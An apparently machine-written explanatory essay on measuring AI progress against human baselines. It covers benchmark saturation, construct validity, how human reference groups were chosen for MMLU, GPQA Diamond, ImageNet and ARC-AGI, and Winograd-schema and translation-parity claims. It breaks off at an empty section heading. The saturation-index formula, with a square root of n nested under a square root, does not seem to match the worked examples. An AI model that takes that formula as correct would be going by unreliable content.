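# Measuring AI progress against human performance when the methods behind AI keep changing

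## Human-calibrated tests and the changing methods of AI

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mostly through test scores, which they often interpret by comparison with human performance. Examples include passing the bar exam, answering PhD-level science questions, and naming the objects in photographs as accurately as a person. Such tests are human-calibrated, meaning that their pass mark, difficulty or unit of measurement is based on what people can do. The systems being tested have changed fundamentally several times since the 1950s. A chess program from the 1990s and a chatbot from the 2020s work in almost unrelated ways, and a test that is a good indicator of ability in people, or in one type of program, can be a poor indicator in another type of program.

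### Benchmarks and human baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, add that a research community has to adopt the set as its shared standard. By the 1960s, computer buyers could already compare vendors' machines on the same sample tasks. AI researchers adopted the practice in the late 1980s, largely for funding reasons. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe how DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded much early AI, had heard promises of machine translation and machine vision within a few years and needed a way to tell whether anything had improved. Its Common Task Framework gave every competitor the same narrow problem and the same public training data, then scored the entries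 on data they had not seen.

A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people gets on a benchmark under stated conditions. Typically, the benchmark's makers recruit crowd workers, students or specialists, give them some or all of the questions and average the results. A benchmark can be used without a human baseline, and many don't have one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found a comparison with a human baseline in 32.4% of them. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the reports behind 101 benchmarks in which a system answers questions about images. Fifty-two reports contained no human score, another 28 gave a score but not the number of people behind it, and only one mentioned a time limit. Developers who follow *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological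 capabilities, state both the number of people tested and any important difference between the conditions for those people and for the AI system.

Researchers put a baseline to two uses. It is a finish line, the score at which they begin to call a system as good as people. It is also a ruler, with which they state in human terms how hard a task is or how far a system has come. One chart in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, does both: it gives each year's best score as a percentage of the human baseline, so that 105% means a system 5% better than people. An earlier chart, which Douwe Kiela and colleagues updated in *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023) for the company Contextual AI, has human performance at 0 and the starting system at −1:

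position = (score − human score) / |starting score − human score|

Suppose people score 90% on a benchmark, the first system scored 40% and the newest scores 80%. The formula puts the first system at −1 and the newest at −0.2, four fifths of the way to human performance at 0. The AI Index calculation puts them at 44% and 89% of human performance.

Both figures depend on how the human baseline was measured. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, people answered 66.9% of two-option questions correctly when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question. They answered 81.0% correctly when they read the question first and could look at the image for as long as they liked. A system that scores 80% is therefore at 120% of the first baseline but 99% of the second. Of the 20 models in the study, 13 scored above the first baseline and 6 above the second.

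The names of tests also refer to human ability. The AI Index chart has "PhD-level" science questions, "competition-level" mathematics and "medium-level" reading comprehension. These labels describe the schooling a person would need. Tasks do not necessarily fall in the same order of difficulty for a machine, and in 2025 they often did not. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, got 50.1% right, compared with 90.1% for people.

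### How AI systems have produced their answers

A paradigm is the shared way of building AI systems in a period. *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (2025) identifies two paradigms, symbolic and neural, while *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds a statistical one between them. A finer division helps when measuring progress, because the neural systems of 2012, 2020 and 2026 reach answers in quite different ways.

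In the oldest method, programmers wrote knowledge directly into the system. They gave language systems a grammar, expert systems a list of rules, and vision systems procedures for finding corners and edges. Where no list of rules could cover the possibilities, the program searched through them. IBM's Deep Blue searched 200 million chess positions a second, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). It rated the positions with a formula its engineers had written and used the ratings to choose its move. Its benchmark was a single player, the world champion Garry Kasparov, whom it beat in 1997.

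Statistical learning replaced rules written by programmers with formulas fitted to examples. The programmer picks a type of formula, and a procedure adjusts the numbers in it until it fits. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists linear classifiers, kernel methods and decision trees as the typical tools. To recognize a handwritten digit, a linear classifier computes a total for each of the ten possible digits by multiplying the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adding up the products. It answers with the digit that has the highest total. Researchers tested such methods on MNIST, a 1998 collection of small greyscale images of digits.

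Deep networks stack many layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step in between. Training sets the weights in all the layers together, so nobody has to specify which edges or shapes matter. The network takes in an image's pixels and outputs a probability for each possible label. These systems became famous through ImageNet, a test in which a program gets five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belongs to. In 2012 a deep network called AlexNet beat its competitors by about 11 percentage points. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that the reported error rate fell from 28.2% to 3.57% between 2010 and 2015.

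A large language model is a deep network that predicts the next piece of a text. It answers a question by repeatedly adding a likely piece and using the longer text as its new input. One such system can attempt any test written as text, including exams for people, so many test makers reused existing material. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing material. MMLU, a multiple-choice test across dozens of academic and professional subjects, became the usual benchmark.

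Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024 with OpenAI's o1, are language models further trained by trial and reward. They write out intermediate work before answering, abandoning failed approaches and checking results. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, this behaviour emerged from the reward alone. The computation used for answering, rather than training, is called test-time compute. A score now reflects both the model and its test-time compute budget, since the same model may do better if it can write for longer. The benchmark most closely tied to this generation is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to Stanford HAI, the best models had reached or come close to the human baseline on it by early 2026.

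An agent is a language model with tools. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as for a web search or a computer command. An ordinary program carries out the request and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. Developers judged agents mainly by SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source software for the agent to repair. On the AI Index's scale, which measures results relative to human performance, the best SWE-bench Verified result rose from about 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025.

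The 2025 essay *The Second Half*, by the AI researcher Shunyu Yao, matches AI methods with the achievements that made them famous: victories over champions at chess and Go, scores on the SAT and the bar exam, and gold medals at the mathematics and informatics olympiads. All of these achievements came in contests or exams that people had created for other people.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. The word used to be applied more loosely, as in Contextual AI's charts, where a test counts as saturating when systems start to overtake people. That took about a year on GLUE, a collection of English-understanding tasks, and even less on its harder successor, SuperGLUE. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) leaves human performance out of the definition because systems can pass the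 human score and still differ measurably from one another.

Their study is the most systematic look at how common the condition is. They went through 61 model reports that large developers had released between January 2022 and November 2025, added widely cited benchmark papers, and kept text-only benchmarks with a clear scoring procedure and up-to-date results. After they had filled some gaps, for instance in multilingual tests, they had 60. For each one they compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅, and asked whether the gap was larger than chance would produce on a test with n questions:

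SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

An index near 1 means the top five are indistinguishable. On a test with 10,000 questions, top scores of 92% and 91% give an index of 0.94, and scores of 92% and 82% give 0.01.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated (an index of 0.7 or more), and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above. The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those older than five, but this modest trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions secret made no detectable difference. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Larger tests were also less saturated, partly because the formula for the index includes the number of questions.

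The figure of nearly half should be treated with some caution because it depends on how the error is calculated. The standard textbook formula divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of n so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate the results. With the textbook formula, the one-point gap in the example above gives an index of 0.002 instead of 0.94, which changes the benchmark from very saturated to hardly saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues varied this setting, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed much the same (correlations of 0.88 and 0.92), but only about a fifth of them remained in the same category. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

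The index also doesn't measure how high the scores are, so five systems bunched at 30% look the same as five bunched at 95%. Akhtar and colleagues call the low-scoring case stagnation and note that a new paradigm can end it. A test on which all language models were stuck may separate them again once some can reason at length or use tools. A new paradigm can also saturate a test. GPQA remained difficult for a long time, but by May 2026 Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) described it as clearly saturated, along with much of the genre of short written problems that experts can solve in a few hours.

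### Construct validity and loss of meaning

A saturated test is little help in ranking the best systems, but its scores may still reflect ability accurately. Current methods get about 99.87% on MNIST because programs can now read handwritten digits. A more serious problem arises when a high score no longer indicates the ability people take it to show. This can happen while scores are still spread out and rising every year, so it may not be visible on the leaderboard.

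Psychologists call the general quality that a test is supposed to measure its construct. Construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects that quality and not something else. They developed these terms for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or extroversion. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, gives the example of LinkedIn, which tells fast players of its puzzle games that they are "smarter than 95% of CEOs". The site has measured only how quickly someone finishes a puzzle such as a sudoku, which is weak evidence of intelligence.

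AI benchmarks have the same structure. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a short word problem, and the metric is whether the final number matches the answer key. Treating correct answers as a measure of reasoning requires an argument, and only 53.4% of the 445 benchmark papers reviewed in *Measuring what Matters* offered any evidence for such an inference.

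Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the claim someone draws from a score, so the same benchmark can support one claim but not another. Their main example is ImageNet. When other researchers rebuilt the test with new photographs collected in the same way, systems scored about 11% to 14% lower, but their ranking stayed the same. ImageNet was therefore decent evidence that one system was better than another, but much weaker evidence of how often either would be wrong on photographs from elsewhere.

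A direct way to find problems with tests is to check whether tests of the same construct agree. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. One benchmark, BBQ, is intended to measure social bias, but its accuracy score ranked the models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks did. That score is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model. The study also found that reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as closely as they agreed with each other. This is harder to interpret because the labels may be wrong, or stronger models may be better at everything, in which case rankings alone cannot separate the constructs.

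Scores on SWE-bench Verified lost much of their meaning within a few years. Akhtar and colleagues report that OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had checks that rejected correct repairs, and that scores increasingly reflected how much of the relevant software a model had seen in training. Faulty checks would make scores misleading whether a person or a machine took the test. Other tests lost meaning because machines took them instead of people, as happened with chess and with the Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.

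The AIME, an American mathematics competition that has become a standard test for reasoning models, carries this kind of risk. Students sit it without a calculator, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. This doesn't make the test less informative about people, since anyone who can solve the problems can also do longer arithmetic given paper and time. Bean and colleagues point out that this inference did not hold for language models, whose success on the easy numbers would not predict success on larger ones.

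## What "human level" refers to

The phrase "human level" doesn't specify which humans, and the choice can reverse a result. In 2024 OpenAI adapted its reasoning model o1 for programming contests. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the adapted model did better than 93% of human competitors in simulated contests on Codeforces, a website for competitive programmers. It ranked in the 49th percentile at that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, where countries enter their best school-age programmers. Some of the drop may come from differences between the problems, but the competitors also differed. Most adults can't program and would probably have scored nothing at either event.

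### The possible reference groups

Some human baselines come from crowd workers, who do short tasks online for small payments and are cheap to recruit. Readers easily take their average for the performance of ordinary people, but a random sample of adults would represent ordinary people better. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, comes fairly close to such a sample by testing members of the public in person, although its most recent participants had to be willing to come to a test centre in San Francisco for a paid session. Other baselines come from graduates who work outside the field of the test, or from experts within it. A few use a single champion, as Deep Blue's did with Kasparov. Some researchers instead estimate what share of the world's population could do a task.

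A baseline can also come from a committee, in which a right answer from one or two members counts for the whole group. A committee can outscore its best member, so its score may be one no person has ever achieved. The same may be true of an expert-level score on a test that covers many fields, because experts in one field are laypeople in the others.

### Crowd workers and experts on MMLU and GPQA

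MMLU, a multiple-choice test across academic and professional subjects, has two human figures that are 55 points apart. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports that crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk got 34.5% of questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. The 89.8% figure for experts is an estimate, and no group of experts took the test. Many of the questions came from practice material for real exams, so Hendrycks and colleagues looked up how well people at the 95th percentile do on those exams (about 87% on the US medical licensing exam, for example). Where they found no such figure, they made an educated guess.

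The expert score of 89.8% therefore represents a composite of 57 strong candidates, each answering questions in one subject. A good lawyer would not also get that score in college chemistry. GPT-3, the best-known language model of 2020, scored 43.9%, which is 127% of the crowd workers' score and 49% of the experts'. Its scores ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry, so "between crowd workers and experts" describes only its average.

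Two groups of experts with nominally the same qualification scored differently on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. LabIndex, a site that compiles benchmark data, lists 81.3% for the experts who checked the questions during the benchmark's development. Experts with PhDs whom OpenAI recruited in 2024 scored just under 70%, according to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. OpenAI announced that the standard version of o1 exceeded "human PhD-level accuracy". Its score of 77.3% was higher than that of the experts OpenAI recruited but lower than that of the earlier group.

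The way the makers chose the Diamond questions accounts for at least part of the difference. Two experts tried each candidate question. It entered the Diamond set only if both got it right, or if one did and the other had made a clear mistake. Under that rule the experts' score cannot fall below 50%, however hard the questions are. If p is the share of Diamond questions that both experts answered correctly, then

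expert accuracy = (1 + p) / 2

and 81.3% corresponds to p of about 63%. On the larger set, before this selection, LabIndex gives expert accuracy as 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes that the experts recognized afterwards. Skilled non-experts with unrestricted use of the web got 34%. OpenAI's experts had no part in choosing the questions, so their score is probably the better guide to how a newly recruited PhD would do. It is still one sample, and OpenAI's announcement gives neither its size nor how closely each person's specialty matched the questions.

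A single average can also hide differences between subjects that matter to a specialist. The 77.3% for o1 combines 92.8% in physics with 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. OpenAI cautioned that the result did not mean o1 was more capable than a PhD in all respects.

### ImageNet's human error rate

The human error rate usually quoted for ImageNet, 5.1%, comes from one person. Untrained people did badly at sorting photographs into the benchmark's 1,000 categories, most often because they didn't know that the right category was on the list. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) therefore used two annotators who had practised first. One practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute and made errors on 5.1% of them. The other practised on 100 images, then labelled 258 and made errors on 12.0%. GoogLeNet, the deep network that won the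 2014 contest, made errors on 6.8% of the first annotator's test images and 5.8% of the second's, so it did worse than the first annotator but had about half the error rate of the second.

"ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge" reports that the first annotator's lead over GoogLeNet was statistically significant (p = 0.022). That test accounts for chance in which 1,500 images were selected, but not for how much people differ, which can't be estimated from one person. The second annotator's result suggests that they differ a great deal. Practice explains some of this, since nearly half of the second annotator's errors came from overlooking the right category. Specialist knowledge matters too. ImageNet includes more than 120 breeds of dog, and 37% of the first annotator's errors involved similar kinds of animal or other fine distinctions, so dog experts might well have had a lower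 error rate.

The two annotators had 204 images in common. Counting an image as correct if either person had labelled it correctly lowered their error rate to 2.4%, or five images, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet. The 2.4% therefore reflects the combined performance of two people.

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison with five trained people over a year. They first recorded every correct label for each of 40,000 images. When any correct label counted, only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five people, and on the 590 categories of objects, people were still 4% more accurate than the best model. On the rebuilt test with new photographs, every model did worse than on the original, but people did equally well, and their lead on objects grew to 10%. Systems had passed the 5.1% mark by 2015, so the date when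 machines reached human level on ImageNet shifts by about five years depending on which people are tested and how answers are scored.

### Reviews of human baselines

*Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) examined 115 human baselines for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Its checklist of criteria, drawn from measurement theory and earlier work on AI evaluation, covers how researchers design, carry out and report baseline studies. The paper concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI systems reliably, even though claims of "super-human" performance often depend on these methods.

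The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a separate checklist for chemical and biological tests, has more specific requirements. Developers should describe how they recruited participants, what qualifications the participants had and what resources they were allowed to use. If the human figure is neither a mean nor the same statistic as the model's, developers should justify the choice. MMLU's expert figure would need such a justification, because it represents people at the 95th percentile, while the model's figure is an average. Developers who have no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer some other point of reference.

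Published baselines can also be hard to reproduce. In Kang and colleagues' experiment on image questions, people who saw the question in advance and had unlimited time came within two points of the published human score on the Winoground benchmark. Under the same conditions, people scored 60.6% on the V* benchmark, compared with a published 98.95%, even though they had only two options to choose from. V* asks about small details in large images, which may have been too small to see on the screens in the experiment. The formats and question samples also differed, so the comparison is approximate. Kang and colleagues don't fault the original figures, which they say were meant only to show that people could solve the tasks. A score for that purpose can come from a few careful people working in favourable conditions, so it is a poor estimate of how a typical person performs.

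### The ARC-AGI-2 human panel

The same confusion underlies a dispute over ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle in this test shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. When the benchmark launched, ARC Prize (2025) listed two human results from the same testing programme, 100% for a "human panel (at least 2 humans)" and 60% for the panel's average. Critics object to using 100% as the headline figure, and one estimate puts the average on the tasks that matter most at about 53%.

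*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that 407 people attempted 1,848 test grids. Each person tried about 33, so the 100% is not any individual's score. A puzzle was eligible for the benchmark only if at least two people solved one or more of its test grids within two attempts. The 100% follows from this rule, which excluded any puzzle that would have lowered it.

The rule is not very demanding. If each person has probability p of solving a puzzle and n people try it, then

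P(at least two solve it) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − n·p·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

With nine people, a puzzle that half the population can solve passes 98% of the time, and one that only one person in five can solve still passes 56% of the time. If a benchmark contained only puzzles of the harder kind that had passed, the panel score would be 100%, but a typical person would solve 20% of them.

The 53% estimate comes from a chart in the paper showing how many people solved each puzzle. On average, roughly 4.8 people solved each of the 120 puzzles that ARC Prize uses to score commercial models. That is a success rate of 53% if nine people tried each puzzle, or 48% if ten did. Chollet and colleagues report higher averages, but for other collections of puzzles and with other ways of counting. People solved 62% of all the test grids they attempted, including grids that the makers later dropped. The figure for the final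 benchmark is 66%, or 75% when averaged by puzzle, but both probably include the easier training puzzles. The most reasonable estimate of the average on the scored puzzles seems to be 50% to 60%.

The panel figure is also misleading beside the 98% that the launch post gives for the first ARC-AGI test, because readers could conclude that the second test is slightly easier for people. The 98% was the score of one of the two people who had attempted the first test's hidden puzzles (the other got 97%). *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a later paper from the foundation, reports average solving times of about 30 seconds per puzzle in the first test and 300 seconds in the second.

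The average may understate what people can do. Participants received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved, with no set number of puzzles to complete. At the median pace of 2.3 minutes and a success rate of 62%, ten minutes spent on fresh puzzles would earn roughly $13, while ten more minutes on one hard puzzle could earn at most $5. This rewarded people for giving up early, and any puzzle they had looked at for more than five seconds counted as an attempt. However, Chollet and colleagues observed that most participants worked through the puzzles in order, as instructed, so the effect may have been modest.

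Some people do appear to respond to such a scheme. The foundation used similar pay when it tested people on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, and some participants abandoned the harder games to try more of the easy ones. The researchers excluded these sessions and attributed the behaviour to a misunderstanding of the incentives, but these participants may equally well have understood them correctly. Players also had 20 minutes before anyone asked them to stop, but the median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes.

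ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* again describes the benchmark as 100% solvable by humans, using the same two-person rule, and lists results for each of the 25 public games. Across those games, players reached a complete solution in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%, and the public games are easier than the hidden ones. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest.

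To score AI systems on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation compares the number of actions a system needs on each level with the number a human reference player needed. It first used the second-best player, but found that this made the score depend too much on luck and switched to the median among players who completed the level. If five out of ten people complete a level, the baseline is the third-best player.

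Both human figures for ARC-AGI-2 are correct, but they support different claims. The 100% figure is good evidence that some people can solve each puzzle without special training, which the makers set out to guarantee. The average is the better comparison for a single system's score. A system that solves 70% of the puzzles is well above the average participant and 30 points below the panel. A fair comparison with the panel would require running about ten systems and counting each puzzle that at least two of them solved.

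### When a rough baseline is enough

For some claims, precision hardly matters when the gap between people and machines is large. The table compares systems with the two human figures for each of three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Human figures | Worse than both | Between them | Better than both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (error rate) | 12.0% and 5.1% | AlexNet, 2012: 16.4% | GoogLeNet, 2014: 6.7% | Best system of 2015: 3.57% |
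| MMLU (accuracy) | 34.5% and 89.8% | GPT-2: 32.4% | GPT-3, 2020: 43.9%; GPT-4o, 2024: 88.0% | o1, 2024: above 90% |
| GPQA Diamond (accuracy) | just under 70% and 81.3% | GPT-4o, 2024: 50.6% | o1, 2024: 77.3% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 2026: 95.45% |

The choice of people to compare against affects whether a system counts as human level only while its score lies between the plausible baselines. AlexNet clearly made more mistakes than a practised person, so a better study of human annotators would not have changed the result. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard that has stopped testing new models because scores are saturated, had three models at about 95% in September 2026, well above both groups of experts. The plausible baselines on GPQA Diamond are about 11 points apart, and the best systems crossed that range quickly. On MMLU the range is so wide that GPT-3 and GPT-4o, four years and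 44 points apart, both count as better than crowd workers and worse than experts.

When the gap between AI and human scores is large, the choice of human baseline doesn't change which side is ahead, but it still affects how far ahead that side is and when it took the lead. The top score on GPQA Diamond is 136% of human performance measured against OpenAI's experts and 117% measured against the earlier experts. On ImageNet the gap was small for years, so the date when AI passed humans was uncertain. When ARC Prize changed its baseline for ARC-AGI-3 from the second-best player to the median, scores rose by about half a percentage point. The leading systems were below 1% at the time, so AI was far behind humans under either baseline.

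How large a gap between AI and human scores must be to count as good evidence depends on how much human scores vary with the people and the conditions, which researchers rarely measure. On one image benchmark that Kang and colleagues used, viewing conditions alone moved human accuracy by 24 points, so a ten-point lead over an undocumented human baseline is weak evidence on that benchmark. Even a big lead can mislead if something in the set-up holds one side back. On one V* question in their experiment, 13 of 14 models that read the image and question together answered correctly, while at most two of five people did under any viewing condition. If the detail people needed to see was too small to make out on the participants' screens, testing more people on the same screens would not have closed the gap.

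## Why a change of method can break a test

A human baseline from well-chosen people shows how those people did on a test, but it doesn't settle what a machine's score on the same test means. When a pupil does well on a reading test, teachers infer that the pupil can read other texts too, and they are usually right. Whether they could infer the same about a program depends on how the program found its answers. The argument behind this worry has four premises and a conclusion:

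1. A score supports a claim about a wider ability only if doing well on the test goes with having that ability.
2. For people, testers checked that link on people.
3. The link depends on how the test-taker produces the answers.
4. A new paradigm changes how AI systems produce answers.

Researchers therefore have to check the link again for each paradigm. Until they do, a score supports only claims about the test itself.

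The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Melanie Mitchell (2024), in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?*, describes a system that successfully picked out malignant skin cancers in photographs. One of its important cues was a ruler, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. A dermatologist with the same score would have been looking at the skin and would probably do as well on photographs without rulers, but nobody could expect that of the system.

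A little notation makes the point more precise. In classical test theory, the oldest statistical model of testing, an observed score φ is a true score θ plus an error ε:

φ = θ + ε

The errors average zero and are unrelated to ability, so they tend to cancel out over a long test. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, consider this a fairly reasonable assumption about people but argue that current AI systems systematically violate it. For a system's score on question i they write:

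φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + εᵢ

Here s(xᵢ) is the effect of the question's wording, r(h) the effect of settings such as output randomness, and g(c) the effect of context such as standing instructions. Suppose a model scores eight points higher on a benchmark's style of wording than on other natural wordings. Another thousand questions in the same style would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be eight points too high.

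### Chess up to Deep Blue

People saw skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence long before computers existed. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) describes how AI researchers adopted this view. Claude Shannon, who published the first article on programming a computer to play chess, argued in 1950 that a good chess machine would force people either to admit that mechanized thinking was possible or to narrow their concept of thinking. Herbert Simon went further in 1973, writing that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

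Successful chess programs relied on the minimax procedure. The program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on to some depth. It rates the positions at the end of each line, then works backwards, assuming that each side always chooses its best move. Searching to the end of the game is impossible because about 38 legal moves at each of 84 turns would produce 38⁸⁴ possible lines, or more than 10¹³². Better play came largely from searching deeper and faster. Deep Blue won the deciding game against Kasparov on 11 May 1997, according to Distillations' *Thinking Machines*.

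Deep Blue's victory showed that fast search with a good rating formula was enough to beat the best human player. It wasn't evidence of ability at anything else, since Deep Blue could not read a newspaper or plan a journey. According to Ensmenger, computer chess produced little fundamental theory, and interest faded as the programs improved. Most people had in effect taken Shannon's second option and narrowed their idea of thinking.

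Simon's expectation was about more than chess, and it failed by its own standard, so critics were not simply moving the goalposts by redefining intelligence each time a machine reached it. Chess also fits the second premise poorly. The belief that good players are generally intelligent was unproven for people before anyone extended it to machines. It rested on the game's reputation, and Ensmenger mentions no measurement behind it.

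### The Winograd schemas and WinoGrande

The Winograd schemas were a more careful attempt, because their makers tried to rule out shortcuts in advance. Each schema is a pair of nearly identical sentences containing an ambiguous pronoun. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", the test-taker has to say what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. A system that relies on word order or on which noun is more common will get one sentence of the pair right and the other wrong.

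The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the test in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) claimed that any system that passed would very probably be showing "behaviour that we would say shows thinking in people". They considered, but did not make, the stronger claim that it would be thinking in the full sense. They called the schemas "Google-proof", meaning that access to a huge collection of text would probably not help a system solve them.

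The test's designers argued that it measured common sense because people can't get the answer from the words alone, so they must be using background knowledge. Nearly all adults pass, so nobody could check whether people with higher scores had more common sense. Some researchers doubted the test from the start. In 2011 Douglas Hofstadter predicted in an email that it would lead clever engineers to find tricks for this one kind of sentence, and Ed Hovy thought a smart graduate student could solve it.

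*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how AI systems later performed on the schemas. Six systems entered a contest in 2016, and the best got 58% on 60 pronoun problems, where guessing would score about 50%. In 2018, systems built on the language model BERT did no better on a version of the schemas than always giving the most common answer. In May 2019, Kocijan's system reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences, and another group's reached 90.1% that November. People get about 95%. Two of the three people who wrote the 2012 paper joined Kocijan in concluding that solving the schemas is no substitute for showing common sense.

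Part of the reason was that some sentences contained clues to their answers. Other researchers had found that word associations alone could solve 37 of the 273. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired, and people repair roofs more often than trees. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for less obvious clues by cutting sentences down to fragments such as "because it is too large". Nobody can tell what "it" refers to from such a fragment, but a trained language model chose correctly 64.9% of the time.

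Elazar and colleagues also gave credit only when a system got both sentences of a pair right, which cut the same model's score on the full sentences from 89.7% to 79.4%. Any system that makes mistakes will lose points under this rule, so the drop alone proves little. But the scores match 244 correct answers out of 272 sentences and 108 correct pairs out of 136, which leaves 28 wrong sentences in 28 failed pairs. The model therefore got one sentence right and one wrong in every failed pair, so it chose the same noun both times. The pairs were designed to test whether changing the key word would change the model's answer, and it did in 108 pairs but not in the other 28.

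*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced a much larger successor of about 44,000 problems, written by crowd workers. To filter them, the researchers repeatedly trained 64 simple classifiers on numerical summaries of the sentences produced by a language model called RoBERTa, and removed problems that the classifiers usually got right. The remaining 12,282 problems became the core of the benchmark. People scored 94.0%. The best systems scored 79.1% after training on about 41,000 examples, but only 59.4% after training on 800. A trained system's score therefore partly reflects how much practice it has had, whereas people need no such practice.

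GPT-4 later reached 87.5% on WinoGrande with only a few examples in its prompt, according to *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025). To see whether such scores would survive a change of wording, the researchers rephrased the sentences so that the missing word came at the end, and tested ten models released between 2022 and 2024. All ten did worse. Llama 2 70B fell from 78% to 70%, and Gemma 2 27B from 66% to 56%, where guessing gives 50%. Memorized questions explained little of the WinoGrande scores. But some of the drop may come from a change in the scoring method. For the original sentences, the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the words after the blank, and for the new ones, the probabilities it gave to the two candidate answers.

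Researchers had expected success on the schemas to show common sense. In 2019, it showed only that a language model with enough training could resolve this kind of pronoun almost as often as people could. The models may also have had some common sense, but the score was poor evidence of it.

### Human parity in translation

In March 2018, Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system had matched human translators. Bilingual crowd workers rated translations of single sentences from news articles, and their ratings showed no statistically significant difference between the system's translations and professional ones. A reader of the title would expect the system to translate a whole news article as well as a professional.

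Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk tested this within months in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018). They asked professional translators to compare the system's output with a human translation, either one sentence at a time or as whole documents. On accuracy of meaning, the translators preferred the system's version for 50% of single sentences and the human's for 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. For whole documents, they preferred the human's version 52% of the time and the system's 37%. Some of the system's mistakes were visible only across sentences, such as different translations of the same name within one article.

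A person who translates an article normally reads all of it, so a translation with good sentences tends to be consistent as a whole. The Microsoft system translated each sentence separately, so its sentence scores were a weaker guide to the quality of whole documents. This matches the third premise well, but the fourth only partly. Older statistical systems had also worked sentence by sentence, but they made so many mistakes within sentences that judges could rank them without context. The flaw in the test began to matter when neural networks removed most of those mistakes.

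The choice of crowd workers as judges probably also helped the machine, since the professional judges preferred the human translations for fluency even on single sentences, by 51% to 32%. In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Antonio Toral and colleagues found that half of the Chinese test sentences were themselves translations from English, which are easier to translate back. On text first written in Chinese, the human translators were ahead. The original result still supports the narrower claim that crowd workers who rated isolated sentences from this test set found the system's translations as good as a professional's.

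### How often researchers check the link

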